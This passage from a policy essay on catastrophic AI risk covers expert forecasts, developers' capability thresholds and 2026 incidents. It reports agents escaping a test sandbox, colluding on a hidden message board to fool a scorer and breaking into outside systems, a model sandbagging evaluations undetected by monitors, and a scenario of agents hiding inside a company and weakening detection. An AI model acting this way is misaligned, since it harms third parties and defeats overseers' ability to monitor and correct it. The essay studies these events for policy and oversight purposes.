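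Experts' estimates can change greatly with the definition of a catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers questioned 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, so a large enough fraud could qualify without killing anyone. The experts judged that 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed, compared with the panel's estimate of 1% or less by 2030.

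The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description of one question put to its LEAP panel, according to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. The question had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, but the Institute had presented the answers as the probability of that progress.

### Why months of argument moved so few people

Neither group in the 2022 tournament persuaded the other much. Part of the reason may be how people came to be in each group. About 42% of the specialists had attended meetings of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers for a living, so their concern is partly a cause of their expertise. Superforecasters may be biased toward expecting little change, because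 they earned their reputation on short-range questions, where that is usually correct.

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people from the two camps to work on their disagreement, and published the findings in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found would, on average, narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

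Probability theory makes this less surprising. Suppose both sides see a warning sign that is ten times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. The sceptic's estimate should rise from 0.12% to about 1.2%, and the concerned person's from 20% to about 71%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet they are further apart in percentage points than before. To bring the sceptic up to 20%, the sign would have to be about 200 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe, and few events before 2030 short of a disaster would be such strong evidence.

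The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer timescale. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity in some way within the next thousand years. The sceptics expected AI to change the world far more slowly than the concerned group did, which would give people more time to correct mistakes.

Asking one more expert won't settle the matter either. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

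### Forecasts that have come due

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a review of the tournament's short-range questions that now have answers. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists had given them 24.6%. One of the four was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of that happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and specialists had put it at 8.6%.

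Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the more worried group did so by less. This is a modest reason to discount the superforecasters' low estimates of risk, if those estimates assumed slow progress. The four questions all depended on the same surge in AI's abilities, so they amount to little more than one test. Correctly forecasting the result of a mathematics contest is also not direct evidence of skill at forecasting whether a capable system would kill anyone.

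The newer panel may be repeating the mistake. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes a forecast that readers can soon check. It concerns the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, developed the measure. The figure was 1.5 hours when the panel answered in spring 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030.

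These two forecasts are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling roughly every seven months, and at that pace models would reach eight hours during 2027. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply soon after the survey, or they answered the two questions without comparing them. The median superforecaster said 2028.

AI Impacts' respondents have also repeatedly moved their forecasts earlier. In 2022 they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. A year later the date was 2047, and by the end of 2024 it was 2042. But when asked in 2024 about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2098, even though the two questions sound nearly the same.

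### Are such probabilities fit for policy?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, examines how a forecaster could justify a probability of extinction by AI. An insurer estimates the chance of a car crash from the records of many similar drivers, but extinction by AI has never happened and nothing else is similar enough to use instead. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike that has never happened because they can calculate orbits. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI development leads to extinction. Forecasters are therefore left with subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork that looks more authoritative when expressed as a percentage.

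Forecasters prove their skill on questions that resolve often and concern events that are not extremely unlikely, so a good record on those questions doesn't show that their estimates of extinction risk from AI are accurate. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be almost no evidence that the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% was better than the specialists' 3%, because survival is only about 1.03 times as likely under the lower estimate.

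Two writers who have spent their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe reached a similar view in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026. They want analysts to examine the pathway to a disaster and the assumptions behind any precise-looking number. One study they criticize is a 2025 RAND analysis of extinction scenarios. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough powerful greenhouse gas to kill everyone. The writers ask why an AI that could commandeer that much industry couldn't also make more warheads. The question is fair, and it shows how much a conclusion about extinction can depend on what the analyst assumes the AI can do. The writers still see real dangers in how people may use these systems and think governments should deal with them, but they object to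 treating extinction as the standard.

Their own judgement that extinction scenarios are "far fetched" is also a rough probability estimate, and any decision a government makes implies one too. Officials who choose not to regulate a company are acting as though the danger is small enough to accept. Posner's method of dividing spending on prevention by the feared loss makes that estimate explicit. A government can refuse to state a probability, or adopt maximin, which doesn't need one, but its decision is still a bet on whether the danger is large enough to act on.

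Narayanan and Kapoor respond that governments should choose policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. This is good advice, and governments can use the panel's estimates to identify such policies. If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of Americans, about 34 million people, and each life is valued at the earlier figure of $13 million, a rule that cost $10 billion a year and removed the whole danger would break even if the yearly probability of catastrophe were about 0.0023%. The experts' median for slow progress, 2% by 2100, comes to about 0.027% a year, and their median for rapid progress comes to about 0.14%. At either probability, the rule would be worth its cost even if it removed only a tenth of the danger.

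Even if it removed all the danger, a restriction that cost $3 trillion over a decade would be worth its cost only if the yearly probability of catastrophe were at least about 0.068%. The restriction meets that test if AI progress is rapid and fails it if progress is slow. Forecasts this rough can support inexpensive rules, but they do little to settle whether expensive ones are justified.

Some researchers argue for action without giving a probability of catastrophe. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months. The co-authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Much of their case depends on *r*, a quantity that compares the growth of the automated workforce with the rising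 difficulty of finding new ideas. After full automation, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1 and fades if *r* is below 1. Estimates of *r* from past data on three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If those values held and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be improving ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

Chan and colleagues admit that the data are limited and that a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent the acceleration. Their first request is that companies report how far they have automated their research, which would help to measure *r*. This gives a legislature something it can check, unlike a 10% estimate on its own. But the argument is much stronger on the speed of progress than on what happens afterwards, so a sceptic could accept an *r* of 1.5 and still think that people would keep control.

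Low forecasts can be a poor argument against regulation because they may assume that governments will regulate. Some of the panel's forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die. The median expert also gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If a forecaster says 1% because they expect governments to step in, a government can't cite that 1% as a reason not to. The surveys would be more useful to legislators if respondents gave two estimates, one with new regulation and one without.

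### What the public fears and wants

In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a post on a technology blog, 53% of respondents said it was somewhat or very likely, and 63% said the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control.

By contrast, members of the public on the Institute's panel gave a median chance of only 35% that an AI event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The two samples differ, and YouGov's respondents may have been thinking of a later century. Still, it would be odd for most people to expect the end of humanity while doubting that AI will cause one large accident in the next 25 years. "Somewhat likely" probably expresses unease more than a probability. Numerical answers are no more stable. When researchers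 on the 2022 tournament asked members of the public about the risk of extinction, the median answer was 5% with one phrasing and one in 15 million with another.

In a 2025 comparison by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, as Portfolio reports. Majorities of both groups said they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, or in companies to develop it responsibly. Both groups also worried more that regulation would be too weak than that it would go too far.

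CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports on its September 2026 poll, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. AI researchers are more divided. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% preferred faster progress over the next five years, 34% slower, and 29% the current pace. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, and nearly four in ten wanted to slow the most advanced systems. The Cybernews survey was small and asked a different question, so it is not evidence that researchers' views have changed.

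Hardly anyone asks people how much AI risk they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, came close with a survey of 111 national security professionals, including retired senior officers and former under-secretaries (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, supported the survey. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate in pursuing global AI leadership. The result is striking because the respondents' profession gives them reasons to want that leadership. However, the majority includes respondents who considered the risk just acceptable.

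The 53% is evidence of what voters fear, not of how likely AI is to destroy humanity. A legislature may properly consider those fears when it decides what to examine and how much to explain. Polls matter more on how much danger to accept and what to give up for safety, because experts have no special authority on those questions. A useful poll question would have to say what people would give up. Many people who want slower AI might change their minds if the delay meant waiting five more years for a cancer drug, and others might want a complete halt if they accepted Hubinger's estimate. Short telephone or online polls are poorly suited to such choices, especially when a change of phrasing can move an answer from 5% to one in 15 million. Public panels that hear evidence for several days before answering could do better.

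## Capability tests and controlled trials

A capability test shows what a particular model did when given a task, so its result is harder to dismiss than survey opinions about what AI will do. But it takes several judgements to conclude from a completed task that a worst case is now possible, and the developer usually makes them.

### From a scenario to a pass mark

To test whether Larch, the invented model, could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, a tester first has to work out what stops novices now. If they lack money or live virus samples, Larch's knowledge of biology will make little difference. If they fail mainly because they can't tell why a laboratory procedure went wrong, the tester writes questions about failed procedures, gives them to experts, and sets a pass mark, perhaps the experts' average score. If Larch reaches that mark, the company has some evidence that the model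 could supply what novices lack, and must decide whether to add safeguards, delay the release or stop.

A mistake at any step makes the conclusion unreliable. The tester may be wrong about what stops novices, and answering written questions is easier than guiding a nervous beginner through an experiment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities. The biological tests cover five stages of making and using a weapon, from the first idea to the release. Staff run automated tests on every covered model and choose an "indicative threshold" for each test beforehand. To approximate what a determined attacker could get from the model, they test a version that almost never refuses, with its strongest settings and the best supporting software. For more evidence, they can commission a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study. An internal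 committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides.

Reaching the indicative threshold doesn't necessarily mean that a model has crossed the real one. The committee makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. This discretion is useful because a model may do well on a test after seeing the answers in training, but it also lets a company explain away a result it dislikes.

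### Thresholds after the Seoul summit

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Twelve companies have published frameworks since then, and most of the thresholds in them concern capabilities.

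OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
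| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI intends these levels to catch "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An attack that killed 500 people would be ten times California's threshold for a catastrophe but would fall short of OpenAI's. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with smaller harms. The first version of the *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, gave the same dollar figure but referred to "many individuals" rather than thousands of people.

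OpenAI chooses what to track by criteria close to Meta's, but it also requires that a test be able to measure the capability. This requirement is practical, but it can exclude a danger because nobody knows how to test for it. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a lower category, partly because no one can study them fully without classified information.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns help with new ones that could do far more damage. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed CB-2.

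Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" as the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets early-warning thresholds below these levels to give staff time to prepare. The cyberattack threshold that Gemini crossed in 2025 was one of these early-warning thresholds. METR's template framework for companies not yet at the frontier includes "pre-hazard" thresholds that serve a similar purpose.

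Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development.

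The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, and a company might reasonably reject parts of it. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores aren't only a result of criteria that are impossible to meet.

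### What a company must do once a model crosses

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for what its models could do. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that if a careful company halts, a less careful one may take the lead, which is also the argument against one country stopping alone. But the public can no longer predict from a test result what Anthropic will do, because that now depends on how far ahead it is.

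OpenAI has loosened its commitments too. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". Under its 2025 commitments, it may release a model rated High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It may also relax those safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. To do so, it must confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Even with these conditions, small increases in risk can add up when a model is measured against its rivals.

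The firmest rule is for Critical models. OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had no such model, and it expected to update the framework before it had one.

### The laboratory trial of novices

Written tests can't show whether a beginner would succeed in a laboratory. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that came closer to testing this. They recruited 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

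If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages come to four people in one group and five in the other. The trial is good evidence that chatbots of that period could not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence against a modest effect. By a standard approximation, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters, nearly tripling it, or anything in between. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, though chance could explain the differences.

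In the worked example of a risk model, a doubling meant an attack every five years instead of every ten. But if AI had doubled the 6.6% rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a 25% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 640 volunteers.

By the time the results appeared, developers had replaced the models in the trial with better ones. No comparable laboratory result exists to show whether models released in 2026 have crossed the threshold. Anyone who cites the trial as reassurance about these newer models is assuming that a year of progress made no difference.

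### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical rule in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On August 18, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. That pause was also a response to an incident in July, when OpenAI's own agents attacked the company Hugging Face.

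On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. All 20 were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better on this test than GPT‑5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account.

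This is stronger evidence than a high score on biology questions, because the threshold is about finding new ways to break into real software, while an answer about a failed experiment only suggests that the model might help someone in a laboratory. Concluding that the model meets the threshold still takes some extrapolation, since the examples in the announcement concern browsers and an operating system, and one version of the threshold requires "many" critical systems.

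Two days later OpenAI released Astra but allowed only a small group of testers to use its most advanced cyber abilities. The company believed its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk.

OpenAI had promised to halt. It delayed parts of the work, at what it called "great cost", but continued smaller training runs under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before it announced the designation, it restarted a large run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI says it had put new safety and security requirements in place first. Outsiders can't check whether those requirements were strict enough, because the 2025 framework contains no Critical standard to compare them with. OpenAI had expected to update the framework beforehand but had not done so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it.

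### "Cannot rule out"

According to its announcement of 7 August, OpenAI acted because it could no longer show that Astra was safe, though it did not claim to have shown that Astra was dangerous. Anthropic had reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons.

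Who has the burden of proof can decide the outcome of a test. Suppose a company considers Larch dangerous if it would succeed in more than 5% of attempts at some attack, and Larch fails all 20 attempts in the test. If the tester has to prove danger, Larch passes. If the developer has to prove safety, 20 failures aren't enough, because a model that succeeds in 14% of attempts would still fail all 20 attempts in about one test out of 20. The developer would need 59 failures in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below 5%.

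Even that may be too lenient. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Making that many attempts is realistic for a cyberattack that software can repeat overnight, but much less so for growing a virus, where each attempt takes weeks and uses up materials.

The best reason for putting the burden on the developer is that guarding a harmless model too closely for a month wastes money and annoys customers, while releasing a catastrophic one might do irreparable harm. The developer also knows the model best and can afford the tests. But nobody can rule out a capability completely, so a literal reading of "rule out" would cover every model, just as one more assumption can always make a worst-case analysis worse. Someone still has to decide how much doubt is enough to require safeguards,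 and OpenAI has not given a figure.

As with reporting duties and bans, a light measure should require less doubt to justify it than a burdensome one. In August, doubt led only to stricter security and a partial pause.

OpenAI has since adopted routine procedures for meeting the developer's burden. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. The company also now uses "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe. It has held back a newer model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published later that month, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards for all developers.

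### Where test results mislead

Capability tests measure what a model can do, but harm also depends on other factors, such as safeguards. Astra was as capable on the day of its release as on the day OpenAI designated it Critical, and the case for releasing it rested on the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 got past Astra's own refusals, though an attacker would still face OpenAI's filters and monitoring. OpenAI's framework puts no number on "sufficiently minimize", so these results can't show whether the safeguards are enough. A critic writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called even the High standard "super vague" because it leaves unclear how much assurance is enough.

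A test can also miss abilities that the model has. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Someone may find a better way to do either after release, so OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities. The framework requires new tests if a change in how people can use a model means the old results no longer apply.

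A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without the monitors noticing. Astra was also less likely than GPT‑5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating intentions in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from experiments in which staff told the model to hide, and they are not evidence that Astra did so in its capability tests. But they make a poor score weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability, and companies rely on that evidence to rule capabilities out.

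Developers run many of the tests themselves, and an outside tester may get different results. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of completing the tasks. GPT‑5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date".

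Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran a different simulation on a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported on 28 September that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its assignment. GPT‑5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

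OpenAI's test suggests that Astra stays within its limits better than Sol, and the Institute's suggests the reverse. Both results could be right, because the tasks differed and the Institute may not have tested the version that OpenAI released. A more capable model is more likely to complete an attack it begins, so the gap between 6.3% and 29.2% could partly reflect skill. Still, a reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would have had a much more favorable view. Both percentages come from simulations with the usual protections turned off.

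### The developers' case for testing

Developers can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that the alternatives are worse. Before a model is released, there are no incidents involving it to count. Compute is a poor guide to danger, and risk estimates need inputs that tests help to supply. The Frontier Model Forum argues that capability thresholds can inform decisions about a model's safety even while risk estimates remain uncertain, and that decisions become more ad hoc without thresholds set in advance. Astra supports the point, because OpenAI's tests led it to restrict a model before the public had access. A regulator waiting for the first casualties would have had no reason to act.

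Support for this kind of testing extends beyond American companies. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It is the work of a Chinese-led group that includes researchers from Cambridge and staff of Alibaba and Tencent. The report's survey of 24 countries found most of them weaker in technical safety and evaluation than in setting up institutions. Many governments would therefore struggle to check a developer's results even if they had the legal power to demand them.

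The defence is strongest on whether a model could do a specified thing. Testers can now answer that quite firmly for cyberattacks, where they can watch a model break into real software. The answer is much less firm for biology, where the best trial had nine successes in total. Testers can only look for dangers someone has already thought of, and most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on commitments to search for risks nobody has identified yet.

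## What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with reduced safeguards, when AI agents running on those models escaped their isolated environments. They broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company did not intend to release. The agents took credentials and some private data, and later gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI.

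Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI to prepare METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to a summary by one of the three, Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately used an unapproved message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the Hugging Face attack. Most of those agents joined the attack to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports said they were after the answers, but they already had a way to work those out, as another of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). OpenAI's scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to beat, so the attack could not have improved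 their results.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had internet access, although staff had told them they did not. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. The earliest breaches dated from April, and the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

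Much less is known about the November attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits. Pylas (2026) reported in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* that the department detected the attack on 26 November and took services offline as a precaution, but kept making payments. Four days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools, and then that the government was "confirming" it. Other official statements that day were more cautious, as Martin (2026) reported in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*. The government has not published the evidence for its judgement that AI was used, nor has it named a suspect or the agency that made the assessment. Burnham did not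 say whether AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

### Comparing the incidents with legal triggers

None of these events is known to have come anywhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

| Event | Reported casualties | Disclosed damage | Did an AI system escape human control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | None | Stolen credentials and some private data | Yes |
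| Anthropic's three breaches, from April | None | Stolen credentials, access to company data, 15 systems that ran malicious code | Depends on the definition |
| UK pensions department, November | None | Services offline for days, no evidence so far of data loss | Unknown |

Nobody has published a full cost for any of the incidents, but the gap between their costs and the dollar threshold is probably very large. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that the pensions department brought in 600 extra people to answer telephones. At an assumed £200 a day each, they would cost about £44 million if the services stayed down for a year. The threshold also covers only property. An attack that stopped benefit payments for a month could leave many people unable to buy food without damaging any property.

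The result changes if a trigger doesn't require harm. OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the July attack under the federal Frontier Act, as introduced. California's SB 53 is narrower because it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

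Whether the July attack meets California's trigger is debatable. In about 7% of the transcripts outside investigators studied, an agent had disguised one command as another. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but the same methods could have misled OpenAI's staff. The test was designed to elicit hacking but not deception.

Anthropic's breaches raise a different problem, which is how to define loss of control. The models were mostly following their instructions, against targets they treated as part of the exercise. Most of these runs don't count if loss of control means that a model defies its developer, but all of them do if it means that a model does something harmful that its developer neither intended nor noticed. The second definition is more useful to the people whose systems the models broke into, but it would also require reports of many ordinary software faults.

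### Warning shot or poor engineering

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". Cotra goes much further, writing that it feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test to make it pass. She expects that agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. Such agents might then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. The agents could end up controlling the company as staff handed over more of their work.

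In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says that OpenAI neglected basic engineering that would have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of autonomous machines misrepresents what happened, lets the company avoid blame and makes its products look unstoppable. Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* collects examples of press coverage that encouraged such talk, including an Associated Press report that invoked the director of *The Terminator*.

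OpenAI's own account supports much of Khlaaf's criticism. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know how important what that team had seen was, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI probably should have cut the test off from the outside world completely.

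Breakthrough Journal adds that every high-profile case involved models being tested, and sees no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released products with reasonable safeguards. This offers some reassurance to customers but less to everyone else, because developers test their most capable models in these conditions before release, and the victims in July were not OpenAI's customers.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) offers a third interpretation. It compares the attack with the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that got out of hand and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm led to the first American team for coordinating responses to computer emergencies, which began with four part-time workers and took years to build up. The article argues that governments should prepare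 to respond to escaped experiments rather than prohibit whole categories of them. However, learning from accidents is a good policy only while the accidents are small enough to survive. The article takes the phrase "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that failures are inevitable in some complex systems, but Perrow used this argument to suggest that society might redesign or abandon such systems.

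Khlaaf and Cotra are largely addressing different questions. Khlaaf explains how the agents got out, and she is probably right that better isolation would have stopped them. Cotra is more concerned with what they did next, and weak isolation doesn't explain why hundreds of them cooperated on a break-in. Saxe says this kind of testing has been routine for years, but the models are now powerful enough for a failed test to damage real systems. Cotra's "50%" is still an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring distance to a takeover, and every later step in her scenario could fail.

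The attack could justify regulation even if it was an ordinary engineering failure, since governments regulate chemical plants largely because of such failures. Khlaaf's account supports enforceable rules on isolation and monitoring, while Cotra's, if it is right, could justify emergency orders as well.

### Facts that would help to settle it

An experiment could test part of the disagreement. OpenAI, or preferably an outsider, could rerun the same models in a properly sealed environment with normal safeguards and give them an acceptable way to abandon a task. That option could matter because 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. The sceptics' account would become much more plausible if the cheating and cooperation disappeared once the agents could give up, and less plausible if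 the agents kept looking for ways out of the environment.

The evidence conflicts on whether newer models behave better. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe its systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. At Anthropic, the newest of the three models stopped after identifying its target as real, while the oldest continued even after identifying systems as real. Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

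Incident counts are informative only when compared with the right total. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, and at that rate a million similar runs would produce about 43. A better figure would divide the six by the number of runs that had a live internet connection, which may have been far smaller. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped a test or faked results. Even if one such case in 100 would end in catastrophe, there would be a 64% chance of seeing 44 cases without one.

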